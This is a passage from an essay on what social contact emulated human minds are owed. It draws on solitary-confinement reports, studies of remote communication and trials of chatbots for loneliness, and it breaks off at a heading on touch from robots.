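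Reports suggest that many prisoners who share a solitary cell are not much better off than those held alone, so being with another person does not seem to be enough. WGBH's *Doubling Up Prisoners in Solitary Creates Deadly Consequences* (2016) says that these cellmates often fight and sometimes kill each other. A passage quoted in Boing Boing's *American prisons are doubling up solitary confinement cells* (2016) describes a prisoner who had to agree on a schedule with his cellmate for when each could stand. A lawyer had met two other prisoners with bedsores from lack of movement.

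Asking to leave a shared cell may not help. The Appeal describes a Texas lawsuit over the death of a man in double-celled solitary, allegedly killed by his cellmate. His family alleges that a guard denied a request that day and said the man "needed to be a man", which the guard disputes. In a federal prison that The Marshall Project investigated in *28 Days in Chains*, prisoners could live with a violent cellmate or end up in shackles. Accepting a cellmate under that threat doesn't show that a prisoner wants to live with him.

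These cases don't isolate the effect of having no choice. The cells were tiny, some of the men were dangerous, and journalists investigate the places where things have gone wrong. A laboratory could remove the worst of these conditions. Hanson expects virtual worlds to prevent direct violence, and the woman's garden could be as large as she liked. She might still have to spend every day with a man who despised her, or with someone decent she could not get away from.

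The psychologist Craig Haney (2009) defines solitary confinement partly by the lack of opportunities for "direct and normal social contact". In normal contact, people can end a conversation, so an operator should stop counting a visit towards the minimum for social contact once either person has asked to end it. Each of them also needs someone else to see, or refusing one unpleasant companion will leave them with no company.

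### Two people with no one else

Now suppose that the woman and the schoolteacher like each other, and the laboratory seals them in the garden together permanently. They have real company, and on most days they may be happy with it. But two is the smallest possible group, and the Istanbul Statement warned that isolation in small groups can do similar harm to isolation alone.

They would run out of news, since each would see almost everything the other did. Worse, neither could get company from anyone else, so each would be vulnerable to the other in Chomanski's sense, as both already are to the laboratory. If the schoolteacher sulked for a month, the woman would spend that month in solitary confinement. She might have to flatter him or put up with bullying to prevent it, and he would be in the same position.

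A third person would make each member of a pair much less vulnerable, and a dozen would help more. Hanson's teams also socialise mostly among themselves, but a quarrel between two members need not leave either alone. Nobody knows how large a group of emulations has to be. A pair might be acceptable for a few weeks while the laboratory finds others, but it should not be permanent.

### What the companion is owed

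The schoolteacher has the same needs as the woman, so the laboratory owes him the social floor too and can't treat him merely as company for her. Two people who enjoy being together can help meet it for each other, so this doesn't require an endless series of companions for companions. But if he visits her for two hours and the laboratory then leaves him alone for a month of his own time, it has met her need by neglecting his.

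If a laboratory creates a second emulation to keep the first company, a further question is whether it is acceptable to create one mind for the sake of another. Parents sometimes have a second child partly so that the first will have a brother or sister, and most people don't mind as long as the parents love the second child too. In a closer comparison from Chomanski, a genie tells a man named Balthasar that a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, can become a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device in the embryo that lets Balthasar alone later change the child's moods and personality or kill the child.

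Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world reliably does what justice requires, and must refuse if people there enjoy cruelty. In the real world, whether he may accept depends on what stops him from abusing his power. Chomanski points out that people who fall in love or make friends usually choose to make themselves vulnerable, whereas an emulation cannot agree to its vulnerability before it exists.

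Hanson's partial answer is that an em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, and the copy will remember having agreed. If the schoolteacher consented to being copied as a companion, the copy would wake up knowing why he was there. This is better than no consent, but he agreed before he had met the woman, and he might find her unbearable. Consent is weaker still if the woman agrees to be copied because the laboratory has kept her alone and she is desperate for company. The schoolteacher's copy needs to be able to change his mind, and to have a life to go to if he does.

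How long a companion lives also matters. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ordinary software practice could produce huge numbers of minds that start out mature and are soon deleted. If dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived long, these minds may have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives. A laboratory that runs a companion for one evening and then deletes him has given him a reason to complain, even if he enjoyed the evening.

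The laboratory should therefore try introducing people who already exist before it makes anyone new. If it does make a companion, it should be prepared to run him for his own sake, even after the woman tires of him. It would be better still to emulate a group of willing friends from the start, much as Hanson expects whole teams to be copied together. The friends would already have a shared history and would not depend on one person for company.

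### Who would protect them

Chomanski doubts that good intentions or a single regulator would be enough. He considers licensing people who create emulations, monitoring how they treat the emulations, and punishing abuse. Each measure would give power to people no more reliable than the laboratory. He cites studies which found that mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's well-being, and complaints in other studies that nobody has a workable way to measure how well research ethics boards do their job.

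He prefers competition. Emulations who earned money could pay agencies to protect them and switch to another if the first did badly, or choose which country to be citizens of. Agencies would have a financial reason to look for badly treated emulations, since each would be a possible customer. An agency might also introduce its clients to one another and check that the laboratory let them meet.

But emulations without company are the least able to use such a market. A sealed pair can't contact a rival agency. A companion who is reset every morning never finds out that he has been badly treated, and one who exists only to visit the woman may earn nothing except what the laboratory chooses to pay him. Competition could protect emulations who already had outside contacts, but somebody would first have to guarantee those contacts.

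Because emulated animals can't sign contracts, Chomanski suggests instead that other people could sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages. He admits that this would give people who sue for a living a reason to want animals abused, and thinks liability insurers might help limit the problem. The same arrangement could protect a second emulated mouse brought in as company for the first. It could also protect the reset schoolteacher, since an outsider could keep the record of his visits that he can't keep himself.

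## Contact with biological humans through an interface

An outsider who checked on the woman and the schoolteacher would probably be a biological human, like the woman's sister. Neither the outsider nor the sister could walk into the garden, so they would have to visit through an interface, the equipment and software that connect a visitor to the woman's virtual world. On a purposive reading of the prison standards, using an interface doesn't disqualify their visits. But interfaces differ greatly in how much of a visit they convey.

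### What each channel carries

Text conveys little besides words. *Generation WhatsApp* (Schwartz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) lists what is missing, including the other person's face, gestures, voice and touch. Text does work well despite delays, and the woman could reread a message as often as she liked.

Voice adds tone, laughter and timing. A listener can hear her sister pause before saying "I'm fine" and know that it isn't true. But she can't see that her sister has been crying, or that she has put the phone down and is looking out of the window.

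Video lets people see each other's faces but disrupts eye contact, because a webcam usually sits above the screen and a person looking at your face appears to be looking down. *Investigating face processing in online interactions via UK–US hyperscanning using fNIRS* (Hakim, Noah and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this misalignment reduced trust and made communication less efficient. An emulation has no webcam, so software could draw her from an angle that made her meet her sister's eyes. Her sister would still seem to look slightly away unless the laboratory corrected the sister's picture too.

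A visitor with a virtual reality headset could enter the garden itself as an avatar, a virtual body. *The Role of Virtual Reality in Chronic Pain and Loneliness* describes avatars that copy their users' real movements. The sisters could walk together, point at the same bird or sit side by side in silence. However, a headset covers much of the face, so the software may have to estimate part of the avatar's smile. The woman's virtual skin could register her sister's hand on her arm, but her sister would probably feel nothing.

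The woman could also leave the garden by driving a robot body. She might visit her sister's kitchen and meet a nephew who would never put on a headset. No other channel lets her run into people who had not planned to see her. *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness* (Austbø, Testad and Gjestsen, 2025) describes an effort to introduce a robot that carries video calls between residents of Norwegian care homes and their families. The woman would be in the family's position, looking into somebody else's room through a machine. How much she valued the visit would depend on the robot's cameras and hands, and on whether it could climb stairs.

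### Comfort after a stressful quarter of an hour

The best-known experiment on these channels, reported in *Instant messages vs. speech* (Seltzer, Prososki and colleagues, 2011), tested how well mothers could comfort their daughters through them. The 68 girls, aged between seven and a half and twelve, each spent about 15 minutes giving a speech and doing sums in front of an audience that had practised keeping a blank face. For the next 15 minutes, one group talked to their mothers in person and could touch them, another talked by phone, a third exchanged instant messages, and the rest sat alone.

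Half an hour after the ordeal, the stress hormone cortisol had fallen below its starting level in the girls who had met or phoned their mothers. In those who had messaged them, it had risen about as much as in those who had been alone. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, was high after a meeting or a call and low after messages or no contact.

The mothers' messages were affectionate. Most asked how it had gone, told the girl she must have done well or turned to things like dinner. Seltzer and colleagues therefore think that a familiar voice comforts a child in a way that kind words on a screen do not. But they noticed that the girls often typed much faster than their mothers, so waiting for comfort may itself have been stressful. Girls of that age may also not have been used to texting their mothers when upset. The groups had only 17 girls each, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

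Other research suggests that touch matters to people as well as to mice, so it is surprising that a phone call did as well as a meeting that included touch. *Romantic partner embraces reduce cortisol release after acute stress induction in women* describes an experiment in which women had a smaller stress response if their partner had massaged their shoulders for ten minutes, but not if he had supported them only with words. It also describes a study in which women who hugged a human-shaped cushion during a phone call had lower cortisol than women who made the call without one. Adults with partners may respond differently from children with mothers. The cushion result is still encouraging for emulations, because a laboratory could add a little warmth and pressure to a voice call at almost no cost.

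Seeing a friend on a screen may help a person recover from stress, even if the friend doesn't speak. Kambara, Mitsuishi and Harada (2024), in *Does the presence of a friend reduce cardiovascular response to stress*, told 44 students to prepare a speech, then told them they didn't have to give it. A friend sat silently in the same room, appeared silently on Zoom or stayed out of sight elsewhere. Afterwards, diastolic blood pressure, the pressure between heartbeats, returned to about its starting level in students who could see their friend, whether in the room or on Zoom. In those who were alone, it remained more than five points higher.

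This was one of several results. The friend did not clearly affect blood pressure during the stressful part or the students' mood, and one measure of heart rhythm recovered significantly only when the friend was in the room. Still, the woman might like her sister to leave a video link open while she cooks, even though an hour of silence would not count as dialogue under the Essex criteria.

### Two brains at once

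Some researchers record two people's brains during a conversation and look for synchrony, meaning activity that rises and falls together. Schwartz, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Technologically-assisted communication attenuates inter-brain synchrony*, did this with 62 mothers and their children, aged 10 to 14. They found nine significant links between regions of the mother's brain and regions of the child's when the pairs talked face to face, but only one when they talked by video. Yet the pairs behaved about as sociably in both conversations. Synchrony was stronger when mother and child looked at each other, but only in person.

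Their 2024 study compared meeting with texting. Sixty-five pairs of mothers and adolescents chatted for three minutes at a time about plans such as a camping trip. Schwartz and colleagues found more synchrony in both conditions than when they matched each mother's recording with those of other women's children, so texting did produce some. Eight of the links were stronger face to face. These results don't show that texting is better than video, because the two studies compared their conditions differently and neither tested text against video.

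Joy Hirsch's group at Yale studied a much simpler interaction. In *Separable processes for live "in-person" and live "zoom-like" faces* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 14 pairs of adults sat across a table and looked at each other for three seconds at a time, without talking and with neutral expressions. They did this once through a glass panel that switched between clear and opaque, and once on monitors that showed the same partner's face live. People looked longer at the face seen in person, and their pupils were wider, which suggests greater alertness. Activity in a region near the top of the brain was also more closely matched between partners when they saw each other directly. This difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pairs.

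The brain activity maps in this study are less secure, because the researchers did not correct them for the large number of comparisons. A pane of glass separated the partners even in the "in-person" condition, and the Essex experts, applying prison standards, would have called it a barrier. The glass apparently let through whatever the monitor lost. Zhao and colleagues suspect it was tiny facial movements that people pick up without noticing. If they are right, the loss comes from picture quality, and a virtual garden that rendered a visitor's face in fine detail might avoid much of it.

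Hakim and colleagues, including Hirsch, later connected 20 pairs of strangers in Britain and the United States over Zoom. Their brain activity was no more synchronized when they watched each other's live faces than when they looked at photographs. However, the strangers were told not to speak, which made the calls unlike an ordinary visit. The paper also cites earlier research in which the gap between video and in-person contact was smaller for partners who expressed appreciation to each other.

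More basically, nobody has settled what this synchrony means. Hakim and colleagues list information sharing, mutual prediction and social connectedness as possibilities. Nothing in these studies would justify using synchrony to score a visit, even though a laboratory with a complete record of the woman's simulated neurons could easily compare them with a visitor's brain scan. Schwartz's mothers and children lost most of the links between their brains on video and apparently still had a good conversation.

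### Loneliness over months

A call that calms somebody may not reduce their loneliness, because cortisol and brain rhythms change within minutes and loneliness can last for years. Trials with older people come closer to testing whether calls reduce loneliness.

*Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program* (Hernández-López, García-González and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 119 people aged 65 or over in south-east Spain who were lonely or had little support. Student nurses phoned 65 of them for about half an hour a week over 36 weeks. Each student called no more than two people a year, and the participants knew their caller's name. Loneliness fell compared with the 54 people who received no calls. The trial dropped people who stopped answering the phone, which may make the calls look more effective than they were. It also can't show whether having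 the same caller each week made the difference, because it had no group with different callers from week to week.

*Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in Hong Kong, which compared three kinds of call to 1,151 lonely older people who lived alone on low incomes without home internet. Each person was due to receive eight half-hour calls over four weeks. Some callers taught people to plan rewarding activities, others taught mindfulness, and the rest had friendly conversations about whatever interested the person. After a year, the people who had learned a skill were less lonely than those who had chatted, but by only about 0.7 points on a scale from 20 to 80, below the researchers' threshold of 2.86 points for a change that matters to a patient.

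About 61 per cent of the participants had dropped out by then, and everyone had been offered some kind of call, so the trial cannot show how much the friendly calls helped. Part of the benefit of the skills seems to have come from seeing more of other people afterwards. The woman would get little of that benefit unless she had people to see.

In a fairly large trial, *The effects of virtual reality and video conferencing*, Afifi, Collins and colleagues (2026) paired 186 older people who had dementia or milder cognitive impairment with a relative, usually a son or daughter, who lived at least 45 minutes away. Each pair met for about 20 minutes once a week for four weeks, either on Zoom or in virtual reality. The virtual reality pairs went on safaris, revisited childhood homes and looked at family photographs while their avatars sat side by side on a couch.

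Neither group became less lonely, either right after the sessions or one and three months later. But the parents had not been very lonely to begin with, so they had little room to improve. Parents with dementia gained more in well-being from virtual reality than from Zoom, an advantage that lasted a month but was no longer significant after three. Those with milder impairment reported a better relationship with their child after Zoom, but not after virtual reality.

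The headset may not have caused the gains among people with dementia. The virtual reality pairs had planned activities, while the Zoom pairs just talked, which can be hard for someone losing their memory. Several of the researchers work for Rendever, the company that makes the system, and the trial had no group without extra contact. The trial's most useful suggestion for an emulation is that a visit goes better if there is something to do. For example, the woman and her sister could walk down the street where they grew up, or play cards.

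Results elsewhere are mixed. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a systematic review, found three studies of phone calls from volunteers. Two reported less loneliness, and one reported no significant change. One programme of video sessions reduced loneliness at first, but the effect did not last.

The people in all these trials could still meet others in person while receiving remote contact. The trials therefore give decent evidence that regular calls can help a lonely person, but almost none that calls could be someone's only social contact. An emulated woman with other emulations for company would be more like the people in the trials than one whose every contact came through a screen. Nobody has studied the effects of living with only that kind of contact.

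### Video visits in prison

Prisoners may depend on video for contact with people outside. In *Just as Good as the Real Thing*, Duwe and McNeeley (2021) compared 885 Minnesota prisoners who had received at least one video visit with 885 similar prisoners who had received none. Those with video visits were less likely to be convicted of a new offence, including a felony, after release, but the two groups did not differ significantly in violent reconvictions.

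But according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such studies, 79 per cent of the prisoners with video visits also had visits in person, so video was mostly an extra for people who already had visitors. Researchers can match prisoners on age and criminal record, but it is harder to match them on how committed their families are to staying in touch.

The Vera Institute of Justice's *Closing the Distance* (2017) found much the same in Washington State. The prisoners who used video had the most in-person visits both before and after the service began, and video visits were not significantly linked to how often prisoners broke the rules. Nearly half of the state's prisoners had no visitors of any kind. A video line in the woman's room would likewise do nothing for her if nobody called.

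Even visits in person may do less than these comparisons suggest. *Far from Home and All Alone* used records from Iowa's prisons and tried to separate the effect of visits from that of having a supportive family. It found that visiting as practised there had no impact on reoffending. That is no reason to stop visits, because reoffending is a poor measure of the value of company. A prisoner may be very glad to see his daughter and still reoffend after his release.

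The Minnesota service also had practical obstacles. People had to book calls in advance, and Justice Trends' *Can Video Visitation Reduce Recidivism* gives the price as $9.95 for up to 30 minutes. Minnesota did not deduct these calls from the hours allowed for in-person visits, but the Vera Institute of Justice notes elsewhere that some American jails have used video to replace such visits. In-person visits were never possible for an emulated mind, but a laboratory could save money in the same way by deciding that text was good enough and closing the garden to visitors with headsets.

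### Conversation at different speeds

The daughters in Seltzer's study had to wait for mothers who typed slowly. An emulation that runs fast would have to wait much longer. At a speed ratio of 1,000, the emulated woman would wait about 2.8 hours of her own time for a reply that takes her sister ten seconds. Sixty such replies would take ten minutes for the sister and about a week for the woman.

| Speed ratio | Wait for a ten-second reply | Wait for a letter that takes half an hour to write | Time from one evening to the next |
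|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | Half an hour | 1 day |
| 10 | Under 2 minutes | 5 hours | 10 days |
| 100 | About 17 minutes | About 2 days | Over 3 months |
| 1,000 | About 2.8 hours | About 3 weeks | About 2.7 years |

She couldn't hear her sister live. A voice that vibrates 200 times a second would reach her as one vibration every five seconds, far too low for human hearing. The laboratory would have to record each sentence and play it back at her speed, so a phone call would become a series of voice messages with hours of silence between them. Her sister's two-second smile would seem to her to last over half an hour.

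One remedy is to run the woman at human speed all the time. She could then phone anyone, join a family dinner through a robot and grow old alongside her sister. But she would lose touch with any emulations who kept running fast, and would experience far less in each calendar year. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that subjective time is what counts in a life, that is a real sacrifice, though a person with a close biological family might gladly make it.

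Letters let her keep running fast, though they cannot give her the quick back-and-forth of a conversation. A three-week wait for an answer is no worse than people put up with when post travelled by ship, and some of them kept up close friendships that way. Recorded video messages would work similarly and would include a face and a voice. But her sister would struggle to keep up. While her sister slept for eight hours, the woman would live through about eleven months. If she wrote once a week, her sister would wake up to nearly fifty letters. Reading them at five minutes each would take four hours, and the woman would live through about five more months in that time.

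The laboratory could also let her run fast most of the time and slow her to human speed for visits. This makes the visit normal, with jokes and interruptions, and is better than letters for anything that needs a quick answer. If her friends in the garden did not slow down with her, she would miss about six weeks of their company during an hour's visit, so it would be kinder to slow the whole group.

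Even if the woman slows to her sister's speed for an hour's visit, the two can live through very different amounts of time between visits. If the woman runs 1,000 times faster the rest of the time, a sister who visits every evening has only a day's news to tell, while the woman has lived through more than two and a half years and may have trouble remembering what they talked about last time. Pausing her between visits would fix this, but then she would have no life apart from the visits and no news of her own.

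An emulation slower than real time has the opposite problem, because her visitors have to wait for her. At a speed ratio of one tenth, if she thinks for what feels to her like ten seconds, her sister waits a minute and forty seconds.

The right speed for an emulated person probably depends on whom she most wants to be close to. She should be able to live at human speed if she is attached to biological people. If she prefers to run fast, she needs other fast emulations for everyday company and can keep in touch with humans by writing letters and slowing down for visits. In either case she should have a say, because the laboratory's reasons for speeding her up may have nothing to do with her friends.

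### Operators as company

Many of the biological humans an emulation meets will work for whoever runs her. Suppose an engineer visits the woman's room at ten each morning, at her speed and through an avatar with a friendly face. He says good morning, runs a memory test, thanks her and leaves. However kind he is, he resembles the guard with the food tray, and he would have said much the same to anyone in the room.

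The student nurses in Spain were also doing a job. They followed a script and completed a record after each call, and the people they phoned seem to have been less lonely as a result. So having a job to do can't be what disqualifies the engineer. He differs from the nurses in that his job is to get a score rather than to talk to the person.

He could change this by staying for half an hour after the test without measuring anything. The laboratory would also have to keep the conversation out of its data. Otherwise he might slip a memory question into the small talk, and she would never know whether he was asking about her childhood out of curiosity. It would help if he told her when each test began and ended.

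She would also need to be free to choose what they talked about, including subjects awkward for the laboratory, such as why she is there or when she can next see her sister. The friendly callers in Hong Kong followed people's interests in conversation, and about 77 per cent of the people assigned to them completed at least six of the eight calls, a larger share than in either group learning a skill. Part of that gap came from delays in training the mindfulness teachers, but people may still find it easier to keep answering the phone when they can talk about what they like.

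The same engineer would also have to come back, because a rota of equally pleasant engineers would leave her like Brownlee's old person, whose carers keep changing. When a staff member leaves, the laboratory should let her say goodbye, introduce her to the replacement, and allow the former staff member to visit.

Even then, the engineer would have more power over her than friends usually have over each other, and she may laugh at his jokes the way people laugh at their boss's. His visits could count towards the social floor if she is free to send him away without losing anything, but they should not be her only contact. Outside volunteers would be safer. The callers in the Hong Kong trial were people aged 50 to 70 who were lonely themselves. The woman could do that work too, at human speed, and would then have people who looked forward to hearing from her.

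An avatar makes it easy to fake repeated contact with the same person. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* reports on a trial in which lonely older people in and around Tokyo spent four weeks with a small robot through which human operators could talk to them at any hour. No single operator can be awake at every hour, so several people could talk through a robot like this while seeming to be one. A laboratory could do the same with the friendly face that appears to the woman at ten each morning, and she might grow fond of what she thinks is one person but is four engineers working in shifts. The laboratory should tell her each time whether a person is controlling the avatar and, if so, who.

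## Simulated companions that feel nothing

The friendly face that appears to the woman at ten each morning might belong to a program that feels nothing. The program could greet her, remember that she had slept badly, ask after her sister and stay as long as she liked, at any speed ratio. Such a companion would probably be enough for an emulated fly or fish. It is harder to say whether it would be enough for her, partly because she can wonder whether it feels anything.

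### Simulated people in the literature

Several writers have imagined emulated people surrounded by programs, usually while working on another problem. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether running the same happy life many times is better than running it once. He imagines an emulated person, Alice, whose life is good in itself and who has no contact with anything outside her computer. Since a human life in isolation might well be miserable, he assumes that software gives her surroundings in which she seems to be "interacting with many other humans in an interesting world".

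Kent himself raises two doubts about this. It may be impossible to simulate the experience of meeting other people without also simulating the people, and there may be no value in the life of someone so deceived about her situation. He doesn't try to settle either doubt. Readers who share them can instead imagine a whole emulated community, whose members really do have each other for company, and his question about repetition stays the same. A laboratory that wants an inexpensive companion can't substitute a community so easily, because it was hoping to avoid that expense.

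In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) relies more heavily on simulated people. People want incompatible things, which makes it hard to build a powerful AI that serves all of them, so he suggests giving each person a separate simulated universe that adjusts to their wishes. The other inhabitants could be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences, or non-player characters, like the computer-controlled figures in video games. Yampolskiy thinks residents should probably forget that they are in a simulation, to avoid solipsism syndrome, a feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real. He also lets people share a universe, with an option to "divorce", but warns that sharing would give each of them less of what they wanted.

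That warning describes ordinary friendship fairly well. The schoolteacher sometimes wants to talk when the woman would rather read, and he has opinions she can't stand. A universe without any compromises of this kind would also lack most of the signs that anyone else lived in it.

In *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019) doubt that more than a few people could stay happy without any social interaction, so a personal universe needs characters. But they point out that characters good enough to keep someone happy might themselves be able to suffer.

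Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and the future of humanity, objects to simulated lovers in *Interpersonal Entanglement*. He argues that romance is among the most complicated things people do because it entangles them with another mind, whose joys and pains they come to share. He doesn't deny that people would enjoy simulated lovers, but he thinks directing the same feelings at something with no mind would make human life simpler and poorer. He imagines men and women each retreating to partners designed to please them and never dealing with each other again. But he admits he can't argue that his wish for humanity to stay together should bind people who don't share it.

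One reader replied that a chess computer can be a demanding opponent without feeling anything, so a simulated partner need not be easy or simple. Another asked whether a lover who felt nothing would be worse than involuntary celibacy. That question is closer to the woman's situation, because Yudkowsky is mostly worried about people who could have had each other. If the laboratory offers her only a program or an empty room, she isn't turning anyone down by accepting the program.

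### The argument that a program could be enough

The argument for counting such a companion towards the social floor has three steps:

1. Isolation harms a person only through how things seem to her and how her brain responds.
2. A good enough simulated companion makes both the same as real company would.
3. A person with such a companion therefore escapes the harm of isolation.

The first step fits most of the evidence on isolation. Isolated prisoners hallucinate and forget things, and volunteers crave company after ten hours alone. The second step is more plausible for an emulation than for a biological person, because software already produces everything she sees, hears and touches. If a program sent her brain the same signals the schoolteacher would have sent, her neurons could not respond to the difference.

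Anyone who bases the floor on experience or brain function alone seems to have to accept the conclusion. An opponent has to show that isolation can harm someone in a way she never feels, or that no program could affect her the same way a person does.

### Harm that nobody feels

Nozick's experience machine is the usual argument against the first step. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, even if the machine could make us feel we were writing a great novel or making a friend, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of doing so. If that is a good reason to refuse, someone can lack a friend without ever feeling that they lack one.

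Critics answer that people may refuse only because they don't want to give up the life they have, which psychologists call status quo bias. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been simulated and that they could now leave. When he told them that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, nearly nine in ten chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real lives, a little under half chose to stay. If people cared about reality above all else, far more of them should have left.

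These answers do not show that reality has no value. Roughly half of De Brigard's students said they would give up a familiar life for an unknown one, apparently just because it was real. Those who chose to stay may have been thinking of their families, whom they would presumably hate to lose even after learning that those people were simulated. To avoid status quo bias, one could ask people to compare two emulations who will start running tomorrow and have identical experiences, one among emulated friends and the other among programs. Many people would probably choose the first life for someone they loved, though there may be a limit to what they would sacrifice for it.

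Even if they are right, a life among programs could be worse than one among people and still be well above the social floor. Someone who doesn't want to count programs toward the floor needs a reason to think real company is a basic need and not just an improvement.

The need to contribute to someone, which Brownlee counts among people's basic social needs, is the best candidate. If the woman sat up all night comforting a program, nobody would be better off. She might feel useful, but a person who wants to help a friend usually wants the friend to be helped. This is a good reason not to make a program her only company, but a much weaker reason to keep programs away from her, because she could meet the need elsewhere, for example by phoning lonely people or helping the schoolteacher through a bad week.

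### What fifteen minutes with a chatbot does

Experiments can partly test the second step. Current chatbots are far from perfect companions, but they remember what people tell them and reply warmly, and several teams have measured whether this makes people less lonely.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes either chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the same AI after being told it would be a person. After exclusions, the analysis included 227 people. The table gives their average loneliness on a 100-point scale.

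| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Talking to a known chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |

A chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a stranger did when people knew it was a chatbot. It may seem to have helped more when people took it for a human, but the researchers kept only the 37 per cent of that group who had believed the story. These people may differ from those who didn't believe it, and they began the experiment lonelier. The groups were also small, and the stranger was another paid participant, not a friend.

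In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell by an average of about six points during each session. But much of the relief seems to have worn off overnight, since on average they began each day lonelier than they had ended the previous day. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week among 362 people who only answered the daily questions, so the experiment gives little reason to think the sessions produced a lasting improvement.

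A third experiment, with 1,381 people, tested what made the difference. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant lowered it by 2.1, while a program limited to grammar, sums and unit conversion didn't lower it at all. People felt far more heard by the companion than by the assistant. De Freitas and colleagues had told participants they were talking to an AI, so feeling heard doesn't seem to require believing that somebody is listening.

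### What happens over weeks

Longer trials are less encouraging. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student every day for two weeks, chat with a supportive bot named Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted each other became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about nine per cent. Students who talked to Sam felt less negative afterwards, but two weeks later they were as lonely as those who kept a journal.

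Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. The lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that the missing element was the chance to give something back. That would support Brownlee's view, though the trial did not test it directly. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, mentions two other possible explanations. The human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and a fellow student can invite you to a study group. A third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end.

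*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial with 183 people that also found no overall effect of a companion chatbot on loneliness or relationships. These results don't contradict the seven-day experiment, since talking to a chatbot may ease loneliness briefly without making someone less lonely in the long run.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which is also the hardest to interpret. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other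 people. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

The people who spent the most time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers accounted for how they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have talked to it more because they were having a bad month. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a study in which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year and found links in both directions. The effects were small, and Folk, who has called chatbots "social junk food", was cautious about what had caused them.

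Chatbots may also reduce contact with other people by making them less necessary. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those blocked for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Most had used AI mainly for work and practical questions, and some asked friends or colleagues instead. If a program answers all the woman's questions about the garden, she may have less reason to ask the schoolteacher.

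Nearly everyone in these studies also had human contact. More than half of the people in the MIT and OpenAI trial were married or in a relationship, about half had full-time jobs, and first-year students live among thousands of others. The trials therefore can't show what happens to someone who has only a program for company. Such a person might benefit more than the participants did, since a chatbot may add much more to a prisoner's day than to a student's. Dunn herself suggests that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, but showing that they are enough on their own would take a different kind of evidence.

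### The same words from somebody else

Comfort also depends on who people think is speaking. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues at the Hebrew University reported nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. All the messages came from an AI, but people rated them as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because "I feel for you" is false if the speaker feels nothing, while a sensible suggestion is still useful.

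The effect can be modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as more empathic when it was labelled as written by a human, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Advice labelled as written by a human and an AI together scored no better than advice labelled as written by an AI alone. An engineer who let a program draft his kind remarks to the woman might therefore lose much of the credit for them if she found out.

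People who know their help comes from an AI aren't always worse off than they would be with human help. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that messages from an AI made recipients feel more heard than messages from people, but believing a message came from an AI made them feel less heard. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which discusses this research, reports that the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate.

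Yet *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, notes that people still tend to choose human empathy, even when they rate the AI's higher or have to wait for the human's. Perhaps they misjudge what will comfort them. They may also want something besides comfort, such as having someone spend time on them, which a rating scale for empathy would not measure.

### Touch from robots and objects

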